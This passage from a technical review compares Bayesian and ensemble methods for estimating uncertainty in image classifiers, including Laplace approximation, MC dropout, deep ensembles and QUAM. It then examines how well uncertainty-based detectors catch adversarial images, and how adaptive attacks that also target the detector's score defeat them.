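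*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the method needs no retraining but that the Hessian is difficult to compute. For a last layer with 1.3 million weights, the full matrix would have 1.7 trillion entries. Users therefore simplify the matrix's structure or apply the method to only part of the network. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) applied it to the last layer alone on CIFAR-10 and kept only the diagonal of the matrix on ImageNet because computing resources were limited. Because the normal distribution has one peak, the samples cover variation around the trained solution but not other modes.

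MC dropout instead gets its variation from dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off for prediction, but MC dropout leaves it on and repeats the prediction with a new random selection each time. The method is attractive because any network trained with dropout can use it without further training.

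The Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout relies on variational inference, which chooses a simple family of distributions over weights and finds the member closest to the posterior. In MC dropout, these are distributions over networks with randomly missing units. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubt this interpretation when the user sets the dropout rate without tuning it on the training data, because a sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the data.

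The objection is easiest to see for dropout before the last layer. Suppose that feature $h_j$ contributes $w_{jk}h_j$ to the logit of class $k$, and that dropout removes each feature with probability $r$ and scales up the others to compensate. The variance of the logit across repeated predictions is then

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_{jk}^2 h_j^2$$

For a dropout rate of 0.2, the factor in front is 0.25. The formula does not include the number of training images, so more data can change the spread only by changing the features and weights. A posterior, by contrast, normally narrows as data accumulate.

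MC dropout's predictions can also differ only through the parts of the network that dropout affects. The EfficientNet classifiers in QUAM's ImageNet experiments have dropout only before the last layer, so all the repeated predictions for a photograph start from the same features and differ only in which of them they omit. Repetition then takes little computation, because the features can be computed once. When dropout occurs throughout the network, each repetition needs most of a full forward pass. *Evidential Transformation Network* used 20 passes, while *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* used 2,048, which on MNIST took more computation than QUAM itself.

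### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, each trained from different random initial weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each network on the full dataset, shuffled differently for each one, using a loss such as cross-entropy that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They then average the networks' predicted probabilities with equal weight, and recommend five networks by default. Optionally, they also train on copies of the images altered with FGSM by at most 1% of the input range, which is meant to make the predictions change more smoothly around each image.

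Older ensemble methods such as random forests often train each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made deep ensembles worse. The usual resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training images, and neural networks benefit from training on all of them. Random initial weights already make the members differ, because the loss has many minima and different starting points lead to different ones.

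This is the main advantage over the Laplace approximation and MC dropout, which derive their models from a single solution. It is also the main drawback, because five networks need five times the storage of one and five times the computation for both training and prediction, although the work is easy to run in parallel.

A version that needs less computation keeps one network's features and retrains only the last layer several times, but this loses most of the variety between models. With fixed features, cross-entropy and weight decay, the last layer's loss is convex, with a single minimum that every run approaches. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend resampling the data for this kind of model, since random starts no longer make the models disagree.

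The results in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* fit this explanation. One of its tests used ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects from outside the ImageNet classes that classifiers still tend to label confidently. An ensemble of ten retrained last layers had an AUROC of 0.562, worse than the 0.626 from the reference model's entropy, while an ensemble of ten whole networks reached 0.709. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of retraining whole networks, though, because these ten also ranged in size from 5.3 million to 66.3 million weights, so they were likely to disagree more than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble.

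Even separately trained networks can all miss the same plausible prediction, because gradient descent first picks up the features that reduce the training loss fastest and tends to find the same ones from every start. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* illustrates this with a small problem that has three classes of points in a plane, 21 points per class, and a test point away from all of them. One class was not favoured at the test point by any of 50 separately trained networks or 1,000 dropout predictions. When further networks were trained on the same data with a chosen prediction forced at the test point, some favoured this class and still fitted the training data well. HMC also found models that gave it more probability.

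### Why sampling from the posterior can be inefficient

QUAM is a response to this problem. The epistemic term of the reference-model measure is an integral over all plausible models:

$$v(x) = \int \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_w\big)\; p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

A model contributes a lot to the uncertainty estimate only if it is plausible given the training data and its prediction for this image conflicts with the reference model's. Posterior sampling draws models according to their plausibility, regardless of whether their predictions conflict with the reference model's.

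Suppose that 1% of the posterior consists of models whose divergence from the reference is 4.5 and that all the others agree with it. The correct value of $v$ is then 0.045. Ten perfect posterior samples have a 90% chance of containing no contradicting model, which makes the estimate zero. If they contain exactly one, the estimate is 0.45, ten times too high. The estimate is right on average but nearly useless for a single photograph.

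Importance sampling draws models from another distribution $q(w)$ and multiplies each model's contribution by $p(w \mid D)/q(w)$ to correct for the change. If half the draws in the example come from the contradicting group, each of these contributes $4.5 \times 0.01/0.5 = 0.09$, and the average is still 0.045. The probability that none of ten draws comes from the group falls to 0.1%.

QUAM's theoretical argument generalises the example. If the product of divergence and posterior never exceeds $c$ times $q$, the expected squared error of an estimate from $N$ draws from $q$ is at most $4c^2/N$. If $q$ is the posterior, $c$ must be an upper bound on the divergence. The KL divergence has no upper limit, so the guarantee is lost. The ideal $q$ is proportional to the product itself. This distribution cannot be sampled directly, but a search can look for models where the product is large.

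### QUAM's search

QUAM's term for these models, "adversarial models", is easy to confuse with "adversarial examples". An attack creates an adversarial example by changing the image while the model's weights stay fixed. QUAM changes the weights and leaves the image as it is, whether or not that image was already altered.

The search looks for a change $\delta$ to the reference weights $w$ that solves

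$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(p_w(x),\, p_{w+\delta}(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ln p(w \mid D) - \ln p(w+\delta \mid D) \le \gamma$$

Here $D(\cdot,\cdot)$ is a measure of how far apart two predictions are, such as the KL divergence, and $\gamma$ is the slack, the amount of posterior probability, on a log scale, that the new model may give up. In practice, QUAM checks the constraint through the average training loss, which I will write as $\bar L$ for any model. It uses the penalty method, which replaces the constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. Each minimises

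$$-D\big(p_w(x),\, p_{\tilde w}(x)\big) + c\,\big(\bar L(\tilde w) - \bar L(w) - \gamma\big)$$

over the new weights $\tilde w$, which start as a copy of the reference weights. While $c$ is small, the first term dominates and the model moves towards a different prediction for $x$. QUAM then raises $c$ in steps, so that the training loss counts for more and draws the model back towards fitting the data. In the MNIST experiments, $c$ started at 6 and doubled every 14 gradient steps.

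In this form, the search tended to return similar models every time, and often it only raised the probability of the class the reference model already rated most probable. QUAM therefore runs one search per class. The search for class $k$ replaces the first term with $-\ln p_{\tilde w}(k \mid x)$, the ordinary training loss for $x$ with label $k$. In effect, each search adds the test image to the training data under a chosen label and tests whether the model can fit it. An attacker who tries to produce a particular wrong class can minimise the same loss by changing the image instead of the model.

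For example, in a classifier of cats and dogs, relabelling a typical dog as "cat" conflicts with the many dogs in the training data, and a model that fits those data will still tend to predict "dog". A lion shares features with both, so a model can classify it as either without raising its training loss much. However, a network with enough free weights could memorise almost any single label, so the existence of a contradicting model is weak evidence by itself. How easily the search finds such a model and how much the training loss rises are more informative.

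The final score uses every model that the searches pass through, not just the end points. Each model $j$ gets a weight based on its training loss:

$$\hat v = \sum_j \omega_j\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p^{(j)}\big), \qquad \omega_j = \frac{e^{-\bar L_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{-\bar L_i/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a tuning parameter, set to 0.001 in the MNIST experiments. At that setting, a model whose average loss is 0.001 higher than another's gets 37% of the other's weight, and one whose loss is 0.005 higher gets less than 1%. Weighting by the true likelihood would penalize higher loss far more. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an extra loss of 0.001 per image makes the data less likely by a factor of $e^{60}$.

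The implementation departs from the theory. The weights are much flatter than posterior probabilities, and the models come from an optimisation path, so there is no known distribution $q$ to correct for. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* acknowledges that using the intermediate models may introduce bias. Each update also estimates the training loss from a small batch, so a model can pass the check without satisfying the constraint on the full dataset. QUAM's output is therefore better treated as a score than as an accurate value of the integral. The score measures how easily a plausible model can contradict the reference, which may be enough for a detector.

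The search starts again for every test image. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, QUAM changed only the last layer and still took about 45 GPU-seconds per image. It can save time by searching only the classes to which the reference model assigns the highest probabilities. On ImageNet-O, this reduced version did better than MC dropout with equal computation, even when both used little. Deep ensembles, by contrast, need a lot of computation for training but little for each new image.

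### Tests on small networks

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* checked QUAM against HMC on the two-moons dataset, whose two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. All the methods used a network with three layers and 100 hidden units per layer. The experiment mapped the epistemic uncertainty at each point, with HMC as the ground truth.

HMC and QUAM both gave high uncertainty in the top left and bottom right of the map, far from the training points. The deep ensemble, MC dropout, cSG-HMC and the Laplace approximation gave low uncertainty there because all their models confidently predicted the same class. QUAM's map had some visible artefacts because it finds a different set of models for each point. The comparison is visual, since the work gives no numerical measure of the maps' distance from HMC. The difference in the corners is clear enough, but the test can't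 show how close QUAM comes to the posterior of a large image classifier, and nobody has run this comparison with HMC on one.

The same work compares the methods numerically on MNIST. Each method supplied models for computing the epistemic term of the reference-model measure, and this term was used as a score to separate ordinary test digits from images of another kind. The table gives the AUROC for each method and, for comparison, for the reference model's own entropy, which needs no extra models.

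| Unfamiliar images | Own entropy | cSG-HMC | Laplace | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Latin letters (EMNIST) | 0.888 | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| Many alphabets (OMNIGLOT) | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.992 |

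Only QUAM and the deep ensemble of ten networks did better than the reference model's own entropy. The other three methods used extra computation to produce an epistemic score that was less useful than this entropy, which is available from a single prediction.

A mixture of Laplace approximations, each centred on a separately trained network, had an AUROC of 0.920 on Latin letters, compared with 0.877 for one Laplace approximation and 0.924 for the deep ensemble. Almost all of the improvement came from having several solutions, and the spread around each one added nothing visible. cSG-HMC is also supposed to visit several modes, so its weak result means that either it failed to reach them or the modes it reached made similar predictions.

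A separate analysis compared which pixels the models relied on. For ordinary digits, these pixels varied more among QUAM's models than among the members of the deep ensemble, which relied on similar ones. The difference was much smaller for unfamiliar images, where variety matters most for detection.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Deep ensembles did well in these tests even though the method doesn't use a posterior. Training finds low-loss solutions, and the ensemble weights them equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds each one. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the disagreement between ensemble members comes only from random training initialisations. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the common criticism that the method lacks a firm theoretical foundation.

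Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and represents uncertainty about which one, so the average concentrates on the best candidate as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its models regardless of how much data there is, which can be better when no single candidate is right. Others consider ensembles approximately Bayesian because their members land in different modes of the posterior, so a few members may cover it better than many samples from one mode.

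Jain and Bates (2025) offer a frequentist justification in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. Frequentist statistics treats the true weights as fixed and studies how much an estimate would vary with newly collected data. The bootstrap imitates new data by randomly reweighting the training examples, then refits the model. Jain and Bates prove that, under certain conditions, mutual information computed from bootstrap refits approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. Both values shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

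Jain and Bates then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the reweighted data and a part due to random training seeds, which control the starting weights and the order of the data. To measure both parts on CIFAR-10, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets. The data part was on average 11% as large as the seed part. It was 30% as large on ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles, and 66% on a set of 900 skin images. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the full data with different seeds, gave values between 84% and 98% of the seed part and ranked the test inputs in nearly the same order. They conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the bootstrap estimate, which is itself correct for large datasets.

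The conclusion is less secure than the measurements, because the proof assumes that the data determine a unique best set of weights, which training finds. If so, different seeds would give the same model and the seed part would be zero. It is instead the larger part, which suggests that these networks don't meet the proof's conditions. Jain and Bates describe some of those conditions as unrealistic for deep networks. Their experiments do establish what the disagreement in an ensemble consists of, and that more varied data would add relatively little to it unless the dataset is small.

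It is also unclear how much a detector would gain from a closer approximation to the exact posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* discusses reports that "cold" posteriors, which concentrate more tightly around the most probable weights than Bayes' rule prescribes, predict better than the standard posterior. If these reports are right, departing from the exact posterior does not necessarily make predictions worse.

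### How the methods rank in 2026

Two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that no method is best in general. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software library, *probly*, to test many methods on ImageNet with the same ResNet-50 design. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting the images most likely to be misclassified, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images very unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty about the class probabilities, did badly on both tasks.

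The benchmark also tested active learning, in which a model uses its uncertainty to choose which images a person should label next. Ensembles did well at this on CIFAR-10, but they also did well when they chose images at random, so most of their advantage came from more accurate predictions and little from better uncertainty.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues separated the two by measuring regret, the part of a model's expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Mutual information is supposed to estimate regret. Measuring regret requires the true probability of each label, so they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and treated the share of votes for each class as its true probability. They ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores identified images with high regret, then again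 on the usual tasks.

The rankings had little in common. Regret's rank correlation with out-of-distribution detection was 0.18 for unfamiliar images that resembled the training data and 0.04 for ones that did not, and its correlation with active learning was 0.18. Noise alone does not explain these low values, because repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave a ranking that correlated with the first at 0.93. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent age, regret agreed better with out-of-distribution detection, at 0.64 and 0.47, so the size of the mismatch depends on the data.

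Selective prediction agreed with regret much more closely, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which mostly the same images have high regret and high total error. The correlation was 0.25 on one set of tree photographs, where the networks were trained on the full distribution of human votes.

Part of the mismatch would remain even with perfect posterior samples. The ideal score for out-of-distribution detection is how common an image is among unfamiliar images divided by how common it is among familiar ones. That ratio doesn't involve the classifier's weights, so a more accurate posterior need not improve detection. Neither comparison included images altered by an attacker, and the rankings change so much from task to task that a high rank is weak evidence that a method can detect attacks.

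## Detecting altered images when the attacker ignores the detector

A score based on disagreement can reveal an attack only if models that fit the training data equally well disagree about the altered image. The main reason to expect such disagreement is geometric. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and researchers often picture them as lying on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Moving along the surface changes what the picture shows, so that a 4 might gradually become a 9. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, argue that an attack must push the image off the surface, because it changes the predicted class without changing what the picture shows. Training data constrain a network only near the surface. Elsewhere, models that fit the data equally well can extrapolate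 differently, so they should disagree about the altered image.

Even when the attacker ignores the detector, some altered images would be hard to catch. If an image lies far from all real images of the class the network now predicts, a distance measure should catch it. If it lies close to the boundary between two classes, small differences between models change the prediction, and that disagreement can reveal it. But if it lies close to real images of the wrong class and far from the boundary, neither distance nor disagreement gives much warning.

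The geometric argument also has a counterexample. Gilmer and others trained a network on 50 million random points to tell apart two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. They then searched for errors only among points exactly on one of the spheres, and found some. These points were as typical of the data as any others, so an attacker doesn't always have to leave the manifold.

### Gal and Smith's conditions

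*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) sets out conditions that would make a model safe from both kinds of attack. It counts an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. This can happen when a small change turns one confident prediction into a confident prediction of another class, or when a nonsense image far from the data gets a confident label.

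The first condition is that the model gives every training image its correct label with probability 1. Its predictions must also be invariant to every change that preserves the true label, such as shifting a digit sideways, so that one training image represents all its shifted copies. The second condition is that mutual information rises above a set threshold as soon as an input leaves the neighbourhood of these images.

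The proof, for two classes, is short. Let $p$ be the average probability of one class, and call a prediction confident if $p$ is below $\kappa$ or above $1-\kappa$. The model's output is continuous, so each training image has a neighbourhood in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all these neighbourhoods, the second condition requires the mutual information $I$ to exceed $H(\kappa)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so

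$$H(p) \ge I > H(\kappa), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \kappa < p < 1-\kappa$$

For $\kappa = 0.1$, the required level is 0.33. An attacker can still change the predicted class, but the theorem guarantees that the model will not be confident about the result, which serves as a warning.

In the spheres example, a network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point per sphere to classify every point on both. A Bayesian network without this invariance would be uncertain about nearly every point it had not seen, so it would resist the attack but also reject ordinary inputs.

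The second condition assumes much of what one would like to prove, since it requires uncertainty to rise exactly where correct predictions are no longer guaranteed. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they do not prove such a model exists. Real networks fall short of both conditions. Nobody can list all the changes that leave a photograph's label the same, so nobody can build them all into a network. Gal and Smith consider this the smaller problem, because a network with low test error must already have captured many of the relevant invariances. They think the main failure is that approximate inference does not raise uncertainty fast enough away from the data.

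They tested this with HMC, the closest practical approach to the exact posterior, on artificial digits whose probability they could calculate. To make the digits, they compressed MNIST images to two numbers each, placed a small bump of probability around the codes of the 0s, 1s and 4s, and decoded 5,000 random draws into images. Attacks on an ordinary network moved the digits to regions of lower probability, and HMC's mutual information was high in such regions.

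Gal and Smith then used an iterative attack with momentum that drew a new posterior sample for each gradient. When each pixel could change by at most 0.2, the attack changed 97% of the ordinary network's labels but only 32% of the HMC network's. Random noise of the same size changed 23% of the HMC network's labels, so the attack was only slightly more effective than noise. The average entropy on attacked images was 0.59 for the HMC network and 0.03 for the ordinary network. But noise alone raised the HMC network's entropy to 0.53, so entropy would barely separate attacked images from noisy ones.

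### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

MC dropout is a much rougher approximation than HMC. Smith and Gal mapped its uncertainty on MNIST by decoding each point in a two-dimensional latent space into an image and computing the mutual information. The map looked sensible near the real digits, but farther out it had holes where the network was confident about unrecognisable images, including one it labelled "2". In Gal and Smith's comparison, HMC had no such holes, which suggests that they are caused by dropout rather than by Bayesian averaging itself.

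An attacker can find the holes without gradients by querying the network across the map and choosing points far from the data where its predictions are confident. Gal and Smith obtained a probability above 0.9 for 76% of the images they made this way, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though they generated only 15 images.

Separately trained dropout networks tend to underestimate uncertainty on different inputs, so combining them corrects some of these errors. On attacked photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.63 with one dropout network and 0.77 with five combined.

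### Tests on small images

Feinman and colleagues built a detector from two scores. One was the variance of 50 dropout predictions, which they expected to catch images near a class boundary. The other was a density estimate, meant to catch images far from the predicted class:

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $t$, $\phi$ gives the features in the network's last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A logistic regression combined the two scores. The inputs the detector had to accept included images with random noise as large as the attack's changes, which made the test harder than one with only clean images. Over several attacks, the AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

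These averages include a case where the uncertainty score failed. The attack was the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. When Feinman and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as the label changed, the altered image had higher uncertainty than the original in 83.4% of cases on CIFAR-10. When they ran it well past that point, the share fell to 4.0%. The combined detector still had an AUROC of 0.954 on these images, probably because the density had fallen for 98.8% of them. The regression was also trained on images made with the same kinds of attack, so the defender needed examples of those attacks in advance.

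Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, studied uncertainty alone in four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, including MC dropout. They adapted FGSM to follow the gradient of the average prediction over 100 sampled networks. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly, while predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled networks whose prediction differed from the majority all rose.

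Gaussian noise produced a very similar rise in uncertainty. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the networks treat attacked images as lying away from the training data, which supports the geometric argument. However, a detector based on uncertainty could also flag images with harmless noise. The researchers tested only FGSM attacks and did not measure how well any threshold separated attacked images from others.

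Smith and Gal measured detection on photographs of cats and dogs. They fine-tuned a ResNet with dropout only in its new last layers and made 20 predictions per image. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller of their two attack limits.

| Attack | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 0.66 | 0.05 |

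For the single-step attack, mutual information's score fell to 0.50, which is chance, when Smith and Gal counted only images whose label had changed. Entropy scored 0.07, which means the network was nearly always more certain about attacked images than about ordinary ones. The basic iterative method changed the label of 90% of the images with dropout on and 76% with it off, so these results don't support Smith and Gal's claim that dropout makes networks harder to attack.

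Better posterior samples helped most when the attacker had used a different model. *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Wang, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) compared stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics with MC dropout, using a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST. The attacker saw one sampled network, and the detector measured the variance across 1,000. When the PGD images were made with one of the method's own samples, the AUROC was 0.85 for Langevin dynamics and 0.88 for dropout. When they were made with the other method's network, it was 0.94 for Langevin dynamics and only 0.57 for dropout. Wang and colleagues ran this test only on MNIST. They cite Carlini and Wagner's re-tests of earlier detectors and call for harder datasets and for attacks that exploit the detection scheme.

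*Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly what random weights contribute. Its detector, BATER, passes an image through a Bayesian network several times and compares the distribution of hidden-layer outputs with that of training images from the predicted class. A logistic regression trained on attacked images turns the differences into a score. Li, Hsieh and colleagues also applied the method to an ordinary network of the same design, using a single pass. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for individual classes ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 with random weights and from 0.410 to 0.729 without them. Some of this gap may come from the extra passes. The gap was smaller on MNIST, where the ordinary network already scored between 0.874 and 0.967.

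BATER also missed many attacks at a strict threshold, despite a high AUROC. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly optimises the gap between logits, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.980, but it detected 61% of the attacked images at a false positive rate of 1%.

### LiBRe on ImageNet

Most of these experiments used small images or few classes, but *LiBRe* reported near-perfect detection on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 that someone else had trained. It makes 20 copies of the last residual block, the final group of layers before the classifier, and shares the other layers among them. It then fine-tunes the network for six epochs, picking a copy at random for each image in a batch and training it together with the shared layers. The copies start with identical weights but become different because they learn from different images. A prediction takes only slightly longer than with one network,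 because the shared layers run once and the copies run in parallel.

The uncertainty score is the variance of the features that the 20 copies produce. On its own, this procedure gives the copies no particular reason to disagree about an attacked image, so *LiBRe* adds a second training objective. It adds uniform random noise to a training image, giving $\tilde x$, and picks two different copies, $a$ and $b$. Training then increases

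$$\min\big(\|z_a(\tilde x) - z_b(\tilde x)\|^2,\; \gamma\big)$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the copies' features. The copies learn to disagree about noisy images until the squared distance reaches $\gamma$, which is 0.5 on ImageNet. The size of the noise varies between half and twice the attack limit of 16/255, which is itself twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. This training needs no attacked images, but it moves the ensemble away from the true posterior, as *LiBRe* acknowledges.

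Accuracy stayed at 76.2%. All ten attacks targeted the average prediction of the copies, and the AUROC was between 0.983 and 1.000 for each. For images made by attacking a different network, a ResNet-152, the AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000, while MC dropout reached at most 0.723. The method also worked for object detection, with an AUROC between 0.936 and 0.972 on YOLOv5.

Several variants help separate the effect of Bayesian inference from that of the added noise training. Mean-field inference, a standard Bayesian approximation, gives every weight its own normal distribution. *LiBRe* applied it to the whole network in one variant and to only the last few layers in another. DIM is a repeated-step attack that randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient.

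| Method | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| Mean-field, whole network | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 |
| The same with noise training | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mean-field, last layers | 0.029 | 0.738 | 0.943 | 0.021 |
| The same with noise training | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| LiBRe | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
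| LiBRe, one copy per batch | 0.433 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.247 |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |

Noise training accounts for most of the success against FGSM and DIM. It changed the last-layer mean-field method from almost always ranking attacked images as more certain than clean ones to almost always ranking them as less certain. The Bayesian methods already detected PGD well without noise training. LiBRe's ensemble scored 0.010 to 0.064 higher than the last-layer mean-field method with noise training. *LiBRe* does not test its ensemble without noise training, so the ensemble's own contribution is unknown. Noise training is not sufficient by itself, since detection of FGSM and DIM fell below chance when every image in a batch trained the same copy.

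It is also doubtful that the score measures uncertainty about the label. Softmax variance scored 0.361 at detecting PGD, which is worse than chance, while feature variance from the same copies scored 0.994. PGD's repeated steps may drive some features to unusually large values, so that random changes to the weights produce large differences in later features even if all the copies predict the same wrong class. If so, the score measures abnormal features, and the Bayesian account explains little of its success against PGD.

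LiBRe is trained to be uncertain about images with random noise, most of which still have an obvious correct label, so it might well flag a grainy but correctly classified photograph as attacked. These AUROCs don't measure that problem because the ImageNet test compares attacked images only with clean ones, whereas Feinman and colleagues, and Smith and Gal, also required their detectors to let noisy images pass.

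### Detectors for current vision models

Three detectors from 2026 look for other traces of an attack instead of comparing several plausible models. Two of them use CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, where their similarity indicates how well the text describes the image.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, argue that an attack can leave the classifier's confidence plausible while changing the image's similarities to many other descriptions. They compare the image with a bank of general descriptions unrelated to the classifier's classes. Their measurements include how much the similarities vary among related descriptions, how far the pattern of similarities departs from that of clean images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly transformed. A small network trained on attacked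 images combines these measurements. They report strong detection on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when the detector has trained on the same attack, and substantial but weaker detection of new attacks. The attacker in these experiments has full access to the CLIP model but optimises only its class scores. The paper tests attacks aimed at the detector separately.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) needs neither examples of attacks nor access to the classifier. It relies on CLIP's sensitivity to altered images. Even small FGSM changes to Tiny-ImageNet pictures noticeably shift their position in CLIP's embedding space, and the method scores this shift by comparing the image with a fixed set of descriptions.

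Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, use "uncertainty" to mean the spread of features across a batch of images and the features' instability under added noise. Their method tests whether a batch of queries differs in these respects from a set of clean images. To control the rate of false alarms on clean batches, it sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the two sets together and recomputing the difference. With ten queries, it was almost certain to detect an attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Older tests, which compare average features, needed more data. In one experiment, they detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images and 59% of batches of 20.

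Zhou and colleagues allow for attacked images being either more or less spread out than clean ones, so they don't assume that an attack always raises uncertainty. However, their test flags a batch rather than a particular image, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger it.

### When the attack optimises only the label

The high AUROCs in these experiments mostly come from attacks that maximise a loss for the label. That loss doesn't include the detector's score, so any change in the score is a side effect. Feinman and colleagues found that the score usually rose under an attack but almost always fell when the same attack ran for longer, so the attacker could reverse the side effect without any knowledge of the detector.

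An attacker who does know the detector can include its score $s$ in the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, s(x+\delta)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values low uncertainty relative to a wrong label. In an appendix to *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues added a term favoring low uncertainty to their ImageNet attacks. The AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.221 for PGD, from 0.984 to 0.237 for the basic iterative method, and from 0.985 to 0.036 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. All three are far below chance, which means the model was usually less uncertain about attacked images than about ordinary ones.

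FGSM and DIM remained detectable, with AUROCs above 0.999. FGSM has only one step to satisfy both aims, and DIM's random transformations may make the score on the final image harder to control. But this gives the defender little protection, because the attacker can choose a different method.

Deng and colleagues conclude that LiBRe is likely to fail if the attacker has full access to it but remains powerful if the attacker doesn't know how it works. Its near-perfect AUROCs on ImageNet therefore depend on keeping the detector secret.

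## Attacks that also target the uncertainty score

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an altered image that the model misclassifies and the detector lets through. If $\bar p$ is the average prediction of the sampled models, $s$ the uncertainty score and $\tau$ the detector's threshold, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_k \bar p_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

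An attack that targets the uncertainty score as well as the predicted label is called an adaptive attack. The predicted label changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. The attacker therefore uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy and can add a penalty for high uncertainty. The penalty only needs to bring the score into the range typical of ordinary photographs.

### Why random models don't stop the attack

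An attacker who knows the distribution from which a detector randomly samples its models can attack it without knowing which models it will draw. Someone with access to the defender's network can draw models from the same distribution, look for a change to the input that fools all of them, and expect it to fool most new draws as well.

An attack that makes the sampled models' average prediction confidently wrong also lowers the uncertainty score, because mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, which is low when the average prediction is confident. The defender is protected only by how hard it is to fool nearly all plausible models with one small change, and models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

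The attacker still has to combine the models correctly. The loss of the average prediction is $-\ln \bar p_y$, and its gradient is a weighted sum of the models' own gradients:

$$\nabla\big(-\ln \bar p_y\big) = \sum_m w_m \,\nabla\big(-\ln p_y^{(m)}\big), \qquad w_m = \frac{p_y^{(m)}}{\sum_j p_y^{(j)}}$$

A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 gets 99 times the weight of one that gives it 0.01, so the attack concentrates on the models it has not yet fooled. Averaging the models' gradients would instead weight every model equally, and much of the effort would go into models that are already wrong.

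### Dropout uncertainty under attack

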